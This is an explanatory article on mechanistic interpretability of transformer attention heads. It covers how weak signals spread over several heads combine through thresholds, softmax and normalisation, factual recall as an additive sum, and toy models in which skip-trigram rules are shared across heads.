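# Weak signals spread across attention heads, and what interpretability tools recover of them

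## Attention heads, features and three kinds of threshold

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention heads carry information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains many heads running in parallel, and a large model has thousands in total. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have often studied heads one at a time and given each a role, such as attending to the previous token. That approach suits a computation performed by one head, but it can fail when several heads each contribute a small part of a signal, because the parts may look like noise until someone adds them up.

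### What a head computes

The usual description of a head comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding (a learned vector for the token), and each layer adds its output to it. Small models use hundreds of dimensions for this vector, and large ones can use tens of thousands. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feedforward layers) as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

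Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. To produce an output at position $i$, a head scores every position up to and including $i$ against $x_i$. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k)}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and the resulting weights, which sum to one for each $i$, form the attention pattern. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor and the normalisation step before each layer.) Next the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, which compresses it to a short vector of often 64 or 128 numbers. It averages these short vectors using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to full width. The head's output is therefore

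$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies and writes once it attends. What the OV circuit writes doesn't depend on why the head attends, so two positions that attend equally to the same source receive the same contribution from it.

For a layer with $H$ heads, the full output is the sum

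$$\text{attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

Implementations usually stack the heads' short vectors and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which hides this structure. Elhage and colleagues recovered it by splitting the large matrix into one block per head.

Later layers receive $x_i$ plus this total, not the $H$ terms separately. A later component can still pick out one head's contribution if that head writes along directions the others don't use. There is a lot of room for this, since each head's output lies in a small subspace of a high-dimensional space. Where several heads write along the same direction, later components can read only their sum.

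The formula also shows why a unit of meaning need not coincide with a head. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on some text. Their joint output then depends only on $W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV}$, so adding a matrix $\Delta$ to the first and subtracting it from the second would leave the model's behaviour on that text unchanged, as long as both results still fit within the limited width of a head. Two heads with different patterns have less of this freedom, but the training objective still depends on the heads only through their sum. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines small transformers trained on a task whose correct computation is known in advance, and finds that the task constrains only the heads' aggregate contribution.

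### A readable head, and the tools for finding one

Some heads are still easy to describe. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "a b c" has occurred and "b" comes up again, the head promotes "c". *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the steps. First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream, so the position of "c" records that "b" came just before. When "b" recurs, an induction head in a later layer uses its QK circuit to match the current token against that information and attend to the position of "c". Its OV circuit then copies "c" towards the output.

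Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. The heads still worked on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also found several induction heads in a production model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, including "fuzzy" ones that match a word with its translation or antonym.

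The previous-token head and the induction head together make up a circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse part of the model's graph of components and connections that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task. The nodes are typically heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a narrower sense, a group of heads that compose across layers. (The "circuits" in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are something else, namely products of weight matrices inside one head.)

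Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove or replace the component's output and measure what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input. Makou and colleagues note that this choice can change which circuit an analysis recovers.

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention that uses three runs of the model. The first run processes the original prompt and stores its activations, and the second processes an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. The third repeats one of these runs, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its value from the other run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Putting the altered value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the original value into the altered run tests whether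 it is sufficient.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that is active on few inputs and to which an interpreter can assign a meaning. It may stand for a property of the input, an intermediate result or an action, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). The definition is not fully settled. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's interpretability researchers conceded that they did not really know what a feature is. The idea is still useful, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses it to redescribe the induction head. For any token X, the OV circuit converts a feature for "the token is X" into one for "say X", and the QK circuit pairs "the token is X" at the current position with "the previous token was X" at the source position.

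Researchers commonly assume that models store more features than the residual stream has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is superposition, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, describe the existing evidence for it as only indirect. Most of that evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns, in the words of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), to reconstruct activations through "a higher-dimensional sparse space". The result is a feature dictionary. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives the formula

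$$x \approx \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $w_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and all but a few of the $w_i$ are zero. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error.

### Whose threshold?

A standard attention head, even a weak one, is never fully off. Its weights come from exponentials, which are never zero, so it gives some weight to every position open to it, though some newer architectures restrict which positions those are. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) accordingly describes full-attention patterns as dense over the whole context. The nearest thing to an off state is a resting position, which Elhage and colleagues observed when no token matches. The head sometimes puts its attention on a default token whose value vector is small, so it moves very little information.

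Attention weights vary continuously between 0 and 1, and no value in that range marks where a head switches on. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, in one text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an earlier token with weight 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and the median across the other African countries was 0.27.

"Sub-threshold" is not an established technical term in this field, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the threshold. There are three candidates, each set by someone or something different.

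One kind of threshold is the analyst's rule for which heads to include in a map. *What Survives the Reset* scores each head by its average attention to the relevant position in repeated random text, and labels it an induction head above 0.3 or a previous-token head above 0.5. A head with an induction score of 0.25 gets no label, although on average it directs a quarter of its attention to the position an induction head would attend to. Automated circuit discovery applies its cut-off to effects rather than attention scores. The ACDC algorithm, which Makou and colleagues used, repeatedly deletes the edges whose removal changes the output least.

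*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) shows how much the cut-off matters by pruning the same graph of influences at nine different settings. On average, any two of the resulting circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges (0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B). This figure doesn't estimate how unstable a typical map of heads is, because Parekh chose settings that differed from one another, which lowers the overlap, and the graphs connected features instead of heads, on short factual prompts. But it does mean that a weak component's absence from a map may reflect the settings as much as the model.

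A sparse autoencoder's dictionary also has a threshold. The autoencoder sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so it omits any feature whose computed activation falls below some minimum (designs differ in how they set it). The omitted signal becomes part of the reconstruction error, but the model's later layers still receive it because they run on the original activation.

Only the third kind of threshold is part of the model's own computation. The simplest type of MLP neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero unless the total is positive, so a small increase in the total can leave it at zero where a larger one would activate it. Many current models use smoother functions, which make the threshold less sharp.

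Whole models show something similar. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the residual stream slightly at an early layer, without changing its length, and measured how far the stream had shifted by the second-to-last layer. In six open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, small rotations had little effect until they reached the edge of a flat region called an activation plateau. Rotations along a single meaningful direction, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and sentences about "she", left the plateau at smaller angles than rotations along a mixture of two. The difference is modest. With the exponent of 2.40 that they fitted for one pair of directions, and assuming that the two are equally potent, an even mixture has to be about 6 per cent larger to have the same effect. Even here, the exact edge depends partly on the response level they chose to count as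 leaving the plateau, though the flat stretch before it does not.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports compatible results in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Later layers, mainly through their feedforward parts, draw disturbed activations back towards regions typical of natural text. Crossing a boundary between regions can have large effects. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token position into the region associated with refusal was enough to make the model decline a harmless request. However, both teams disturbed the whole residual stream rather than the outputs of particular heads. Their results make it plausible that the model ignores some weak head signals, but they don't identify any such signals.

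A signal can fall below one of these cut-offs and clear the others. If ten heads each raise the logit of the correct token by 0.1, an analyst who keeps only heads with an effect of at least 0.5 discards all ten, yet together they add 1.0, which multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. The heads' outputs can add directly to the logits without having to clear any neuron's cut-off. A dictionary trained on the layer's summed output might represent the total as one strongly active feature. Conversely, a head can pass the analyst's test on its attention pattern while the vector it writes stays inside a plateau and changes almost nothing downstream. A feature too weak for the dictionary to detect may still activate a neuron that was already close to its cut-off.

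### Distribution, polysemanticity and superposition

A distributed pattern is a signal that several heads carry together and no single head carries in full. The term doesn't imply that heads are scarce, since a layer with spare heads could also divide the work this way. Heads that work together can still be interpretable individually. Luger and colleagues point to a group of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that together handle line breaks, a complex behaviour, although each head makes sense on its own.

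A polysemantic head performs several unrelated behaviours, as one of the heads in *HeadVis* appears to do with split years, split words and newlines. A head can do this without superposition, although people familiar with polysemantic neurons may assume otherwise. Because a head can write along dozens of directions, it can give each behaviour its own, and later components can distinguish the behaviours from that head's output alone. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell which one applies.

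Attention superposition, in the strict sense, means storing more attentional features than there are heads by spreading the features across shared heads. An attentional feature is a single meaningful act of moving information between tokens. Both conditions are necessary. If each head in a layer were polysemantic but kept three behaviours separate, the layer would have three times as many attentional features as heads, but none would be spread across heads. One toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, meets the strict definition by construction. The researchers generated five attentional features, each of which a single head could implement, and trained a model with fewer than five heads to reproduce them. No one has such a list of features for a real language model, so their number can't be compared with the number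 of heads in the same way.

In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an attention unit as being in superposition when it is spread across multiple heads, but that alone is only distribution. In May 2023 Anthropic reported a small trained model in which each of several rules occupied at least two heads. It called this attention head superposition because it believed there were more rules than the heads could hold separately. Two months later Anthropic had found that two heads can implement a large number of such rules without error, and its researchers were no longer sure the name fitted. A commenter on the forum post *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* concluded that an algorithm may look spread out only because the analyst has not understood it.

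The strict claim remains a suspicion for large models. In May 2026 Luger and colleagues wrote that they expected some attentional features to be spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They described two findings that would interest them. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads that attend between the same tokens are viewed together. The other, which would be easier to overlook, is a feature hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which has a sensible interpretation when it is strongly active.

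## How weak outputs from several heads produce a joint effect

A signal spread weakly across many heads can matter only if a later part of the model responds to their total. The heads' own layer only adds their outputs, so if ten heads each contribute a tenth of a vector, losing one shrinks the vector by a tenth. An all-or-nothing effect, where seven heads have no effect but eight do, needs a later nonlinear step. That step can be an MLP unit, the softmax inside a later head, the normalisation before a later layer, or the softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

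Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a component writes into a subspace of the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, so heads many layers apart can add to the same total. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information by reading a direction and writing its negative.

### Ten heads and one threshold

Suppose ten heads each write 0.1 along the same direction, and let $s$ be the total along it. A later MLP unit computes $\text{ReLU}(s - 0.75)$, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. If only one head writes, $s$ is 0.1 and the unit outputs 0. With seven heads, it still outputs 0. With eight it outputs 0.05, and with all ten it outputs 0.25.

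Other readers (later components that respond to this direction) would produce different outputs from the same ten heads. A linear reader outputs $s$. A saturating reader outputs $\min(s, 0.5)$, which stops increasing once five heads have written.

| Heads writing | Total $s$ | Linear reader | Threshold reader | Saturating reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
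| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The heads are identical in every column, so how much a head matters depends on the component that reads its output as well as on the head itself, and an ablation score for one head reflects both. Any eight heads would do, so the eighth isn't special. The rest of the model can also change how many heads are needed. If another component already writes 0.7 along the direction in some context, a single head is enough there.

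A small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied has a threshold of roughly this kind. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports that an activation above 2 on any one of a group of its MLP neurons is enough to force the answer "satisfiable". The on/off description is only approximate. The study counted an activation of 0.5 as "high" when reading these neurons, but had to set the "high" output to 2 when replacing them with a Boolean rule, because using 0.5 in both places noticeably changed the model's answers.

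Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, measured how much individual attention heads contribute to the input of MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They selected neurons that promote one particular next token, and scored each earlier head by the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights. They found that different heads drive the same neuron in different contexts. For example, the neuron for "number" receives input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number". But they counted a head as active only if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average, and this choice of cut-off leaves out weaker contributors.

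Softmax can be almost as abrupt as ReLU, although it has no sharp corner. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two positions, and one starts with a score 5 points lower, which gives it 0.7 per cent of the attention. If ten earlier heads each raise that position's score by 1, the first lifts its share only to 1.8 per cent. Five heads bring it to 50 per cent, and ten bring it to 99.3 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to two tokens competing at the output. Always choosing the most likely token adds a true cut-off there, because four heads leave the choice unchanged and six reverse it.

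Normalisation behaves more like the saturating reader. It rescales the whole residual vector to a standard length. If the heads write $s$ along one direction and the rest of the vector has length $R$ at right angles to it, the direction's share of the rescaled vector is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + R^2}}$$

This grows in proportion to $s$ while $s$ is small and levels off once $s$ is large compared with $R$. A large write along another direction increases $R$, which weakens the contribution of all ten heads.

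Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for similar types of reader in a real circuit, and described them as logic gates. In an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share, as with the linear reader. In an OR gate any single input suffices, which is an extreme case of saturation. An AND gate needs every input. (With ten heads writing 0.1 each, that would take a cut-off of about 0.95. A cut-off of 0.75 makes a looser gate that needs any eight of the ten.)

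Their main test case was GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They combined the two directions of activation patching. Putting altered activations into the original run reveals AND and ADDER connections, while putting original activations into the altered run reveals OR and ADDER connections. Comparing the results separates the three types. As the gate names suggest, removing one input to an OR gate did little damage. Removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one for an AND gate, but considerably more for an ADDER gate.

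OR gates almost always joined components that do the same job, while AND gates usually joined components that do different jobs. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. The proportions of the three types depended strongly on the search method, so it's harder to say how common each one is. When the two patching directions produce circuits of different sizes, some ADDER connections are also misclassified as AND or OR.

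### Weak evidence, parity and redundancy

A head's effect on a later component is separate from how well an observer who saw only that head's output could guess the answer. If the ten heads always switch on and off together, an observer who measures one of them precisely knows what all ten are doing. But that head alone has no effect on the ReLU unit, because its output is below the unit's threshold.

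Sometimes each head reveals very little. Suppose a text has one of two equally common properties, and a head's output is normally distributed for each, with the same standard deviation but means 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best way to guess the property from this head alone is to check which side of the midpoint between the means its output falls on. This guess is right with probability $\Phi(0.1)$, or about 54 per cent, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

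Now add up $n$ such heads whose variations are independent. The gap grows by a factor of $n$, but the spread grows only by $\sqrt{n}$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

With 100 heads, the gap is 2 standard deviations and the accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, about 84 per cent. This only requires a reader that adds the heads' outputs and compares the total with a cut-off; the heads don't need to interact.

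The benefit of combining heads depends heavily on their independence. If the variations of any two heads have a correlation of 0.1, the accuracy of 100 heads falls to about 62 per cent, and adding more heads can't raise it above 63 per cent. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so some shared error seems likely. Multiplying a head's weak signal by the number of heads doesn't give the strength of the joint signal.

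In a parity example, two heads each independently write 0 or 1 with equal probability along the same direction, and the answer is "odd" if exactly one of them writes 1. Either head's output alone leaves the answer at 50:50 and so carries zero bits about it, but the two outputs together determine the answer and carry one bit. Adding the outputs preserves this bit, because the sum $s$ is 1 for "odd" and 0 or 2 for "even". Neither a linear reader nor a single threshold can extract the bit from $s$, because 1 has to give a different result from both 0 and 2. Two ReLU units can extract it by computing $\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1)$, which equals 0, 1 and 0 for $s = 0$, 1 and 2.

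In pure redundancy, both heads write the same bit, which is the answer. Each head alone carries one bit of information about the answer, and the two together still carry only one.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a common accounting for such cases. The information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ splits into four non-negative parts:

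$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Red (redundancy) is the information that each source supplies on its own, $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are the information that only the first or only the second supplies, and Syn (synergy) is the information available only from the two together. The first source alone therefore carries $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and the second carries $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. Both sums are zero in the parity example, so the whole bit is synergy, while in the redundant example the whole bit is redundancy.

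Pooled weak evidence can be divided into redundant, unique and synergistic information in more than one way. One head with a gap of 0.2 standard deviations carries about 0.007 bits, and two independent ones together carry about 0.014. The two individual amounts and the total give three equations for four unknowns (the redundancy, each head's unique information and the synergy), so the split depends on an extra rule for measuring redundancy. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Under that rule, the heads share 0.007 bits of redundant information, neither has any unique information, and the remaining 0.007 bits count as synergy, although the heads merely add. A different rule could classify nearly all of the 0.014 bits as unique.

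Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that outside the standard Gaussian setting, the minimum rule gives only an upper bound on redundancy and may be inappropriate. The equations fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, so overstating one overstates the other by the same amount. This could affect measurements on real heads because, according to Riedl and Rosas, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses the minimum rule. The full decomposition also becomes intractable at six or more sources, so nobody could compute it even for the ten-head example.

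Only the parity heads are "individually uninformative". A head that is right 54 per cent of the time is weakly informative, and a redundant head is fully informative but dispensable. Whether a parity head alone gives exactly zero information about the answer depends on the inputs as well as on the heads. If the first head writes 1 on 60 per cent of texts instead of 50, an observer who sees only the second head can guess the answer correctly 60 per cent of the time. Natural text is rarely balanced enough for the information to be exactly zero.

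The cases also differ in what happens when a head fails. Riedl and Rosas describe redundancy as robust and synergy as fragile. Losing one of two parity heads leaves the observer guessing at chance, while losing one of two redundant heads changes nothing. Losing one of 100 independent weak heads lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Tests that remove heads from real models have found both cooperation and substitution. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports GPT-2 heads that have weak effects alone but clear effects in pairs, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a cooperating cluster and a group of interchangeable backups in the same model. These tests measure effects on the output, so they don't show that any head carries zero bits.

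### Factual recall as a sum

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) described outputs adding together in a real language model. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as country, sport and capital city, and used only facts for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits.

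They mainly used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that maps the residual stream to logits. This gives the amount the component directly adds to each token's logit. They also split each head's contribution by source token into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of").

Some heads, called subject heads, get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject whether or not those facts are relevant to the question. For example, they promote "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many countries, or many sports, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token mostly promote answers of the right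 type. When the question is which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy" becomes the top answer because it is promoted both as a fact about the Colosseum and as a country.

One mixed head illustrates how small contributions add up. For the prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, its contribution from the relation tokens is slightly higher for "games" (1.08) than for "basketball" (1.03). Its contribution from the subject tokens adds 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", so the head's total is higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

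After Chughtai and colleagues excluded several components that suppressed the answer, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct token's logit across the dataset, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. Cutting the direct path from any one group to the logits increased the loss, but the size of the increase varied widely. It was 710 per cent when they cut the relation heads' path for countries, and only 17 per cent when they cut the subject heads' path for sports.

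They call this pattern the additive motif and illustrate it with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the "true" logit if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias favours "false" by 1.5. Only a number that passes both tests gets a total of 2, which exceeds the bias. This has the same structure as the ten-head example, but with two heads and with the final choice between logits as the threshold.

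The study's definition also requires the contributions to differ in kind, so ten identical heads writing along one direction wouldn't qualify. The heads it identifies are mostly readable on their own, and relatively few of them account for most of the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that a model reaches an answer by summing partial ones, but it provides little evidence about signals spread thinly over many unreadable heads.

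Chughtai and colleagues set out to find such signals. They sketched a hypothetical pair of heads that could handle three tasks, A, B and C. The first head writes $A + 2B - 2C$ and the second writes $A - 2B + 2C$. When both are active, the B and C terms cancel and leave $2A$. When only the first is active, B has the largest score, and when only the second is active, C does. Someone looking at either head alone would not guess that it helps with A. This scheme works only if heads use the relation to decide which fact to extract, and heads in Pythia-2.8b did too little of this. Results also vary with model size. In Pythia-6.9b, one of the main relation heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, which means that information about the subject had already reached the relation tokens.

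Later work found heads that affect the output through paths that direct logit attribution misses. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studied how the open model GPT-J adds two numbers. Patching 17 of its 448 heads together produced 80 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 wrote representations of the two numbers that mostly fed later MLPs, so most of their influence passed through a nonlinear step before reaching the logits.

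Factual recall can also work by selection rather than summation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer in which one vector holds the subject's answers for every possible relation, together with a binary code for the relation the prompt asks about. In each later layer, one bit of the code determines which of two heads reads from the relation token, while the other attends to the start-of-text token. The construction proves that attention can select the answer, but not that trained models work this way.

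Another result suggests that two heads can sometimes matter more than the many others. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts containing a false statement that competed with the true fact. Removing two heads together cut the rate at which the model gave the true fact from 4.13 per cent to 0.65 per cent. The model rarely gave the true fact in this setting even with both heads intact, so the result may not carry over to ordinary recall.

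### When interference helps

In Pythia, the heads' contributions overlap on the right answer, which is useful. Researchers have more often treated overlap as a drawback of superposition. If two features' directions aren't at right angles, activating one partly activates the other, and the model has to filter out this interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that this view is incomplete when features are correlated.

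They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage and ignored their order. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in a much smaller space, typically of several hundred dimensions. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the network's reconstruction of word $i$ is

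$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the word's own signal, the sum is interference from the other words, and $b_i$ is a bias. This has the same form as $\text{ReLU}(s - 0.75)$. Many small terms add up, and the unit responds if their total exceeds the amount that a negative bias subtracts.

For rare, unrelated words the interference is noise, and the best solution keeps their directions nearly at right angles and uses the bias to remove the remaining interference. But "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so if their directions overlap positively, "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network reconstructed the word very poorly when it was presented alone, but in real passages it recovered more than half of the variation in whether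 the word appeared. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When similar passages lacked the word, the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false positive.

A very small compressed space and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both favoured solutions that exploit correlations. Filtering needs a direction of about unit length for each word it represents, so its total squared weight grows with the number of words. Exploiting correlations needs a total squared weight only about equal to the number of dimensions. Weight decay is also common in language-model training, which gives some reason to expect helpful interference in language models.

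The experiment contains no attention heads, so it supports only an analogy. A head's small write along a direction used mainly for something else may be useful evidence if the two tend to occur together in text. An analyst who discards every such write as noise could lose part of the signal. Correlation weakens pooled evidence when heads share errors, but here the correlation is between words, which carry information about one another.

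One network can use both ways of handling interference. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, while another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear step.

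## Small trained models in which one rule is spread over several heads

Most of the heads that add up facts in Pythia can be understood individually, so they don't show whether several heads can share a rule that none of them computes alone. Researchers have studied this question in very small transformers trained on artificial token sequences. Because the researchers write the rules that generate the sequences, they know what the model has to learn and can check which heads each rule needs. Most of these experiments use rules called skip-trigrams.

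### Why one head confuses some rules

A skip-trigram A … B → C is a rule that if A has appeared anywhere earlier in the text and the current token is B, the next token is likely to be C. An example in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) is "keep … in → mind", as in "keep the deadline in mind". One head can implement this rule by attending from "in" (the destination) back to "keep" (the source). Its OV circuit then reads "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

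The trouble starts when the same head also has to handle "keep … at → bay". Its QK circuit must now send attention to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must turn "keep" into higher logits for both "mind" and "bay". Write $\alpha(d, s)$ for the attention from destination $d$ to source $s$, and $v(s, c)$ for how much reading $s$ raises output $c$. The head then adds

$$\ell(s, d, c) = \alpha(d, s)\, v(s, c)$$

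to the logit of $c$. The destination appears only in $\alpha$, which scales every output by the same amount and can't change their order. So the head also promotes "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind". This is the skip-trigram bug, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021.

The model can't fully fix this by using the current token alone. It could make "mind" more likely after every "in", but then it would predict "mind" too often in texts that don't contain "keep". *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* proposes changing attention so that a single score can depend on three tokens, whereas an ordinary attention layer has to combine heads.

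Anthropic calls rules like these OV-incoherent. They require different outputs for the same source token depending on the destination, but the OV circuit receives only the source.

### Three rules in two heads

Suppose a layer has two heads and has to learn three such rules: A … B1 → C1, A … B2 → C2 and A … B3 → C3. Head 1 attends to A when the current token is B1 or B3, and head 2 attends to A when the current token is B2 or B3. Otherwise, each head attends to a token for which its output is zero. When head 1 attends to A, it adds +2, −2 and +1.5 to the logits of C1, C2 and C3, respectively. When head 2 attends to A, it adds −2, +2 and +1.5.

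| Current token | Heads reading A | C1 | C2 | C3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Head 1 | +2 | −2 | +1.5 | C1 |
| B2 | Head 2 | −2 | +2 | +1.5 | C2 |
| B3 | Both | 0 | 0 | +3 | C3 |

In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin and colleagues set the weights of a two-head model by hand so that the heads produce C3 together, though neither would alone. Head 1's top output is C1 and head 2's is C2, but these cancel when both heads are active, and the two smaller contributions to C3 add up. Someone who labelled each head by its top output would find a C1 head and a C2 head but miss the third rule.

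The cancellation isn't necessary. Suppose each head writes $p$ to its own output, $-q$ to the other head's output and $r$ to the shared one. The first two rules work if $p > r$, and the third works if $2r > p - q$. With $p = 2$, $r = 1.5$ and $q = 0$, the totals for C1, C2 and C3 after B3 are 2, 2 and 3, so C3 still wins, but by 1 instead of 3. The negative writes make the shared rule more reliable. If only these three outputs compete, the original numbers give C3 a probability of 91 per cent after B3, but give C1 only 62 per cent after B1, because C3 is close behind it. Multiplying all the writes by the same factor greater than 1 makes every prediction more confident without changing which output wins.

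With more heads, this type of code can hold many more rules, because each rule can use a different group of heads. $H$ heads can form $2^H - 1$ nonempty groups. Suppose each of the $n$ heads in a rule's group writes $1/\sqrt{n}$ to that rule's output, and the other heads write nothing to it. When exactly those $n$ heads read A, the rule's output gets a total of $\sqrt{n}$, and the output of any rule with a different group gets less. Four heads could therefore serve 15 rules that all read the same source token, although some of the margins would be small.

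### Anthropic's two explanations

In May 2023, Anthropic found each rule spread over at least two heads in small one-layer transformers trained on a task with more rules than heads. The training sequences were tokens drawn uniformly at random, except that certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. The researchers drew wiring diagrams showing which heads attended between which tokens and what each head then wrote. These were readable for a few rules but soon became too complex. The researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading, and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments discussed at a lab meeting.

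They did not yet understand the algorithm the model had learned. In July, Anthropic described an algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. For example, with the rules 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, the first head always attends from the current token to itself and promotes the token that would complete the rule. The second head attends to 0 if it is present, in which case it writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

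| Text so far | First head | Second head | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | raises 4 | nothing | raises 4 |
| 0 … 2 | raises 5 | nothing | raises 5 |
| 1, with no 0 | raises 4 | lowers 4 equally | none |
| 2, with no 0 | raises 5 | lowers 5 equally | none |

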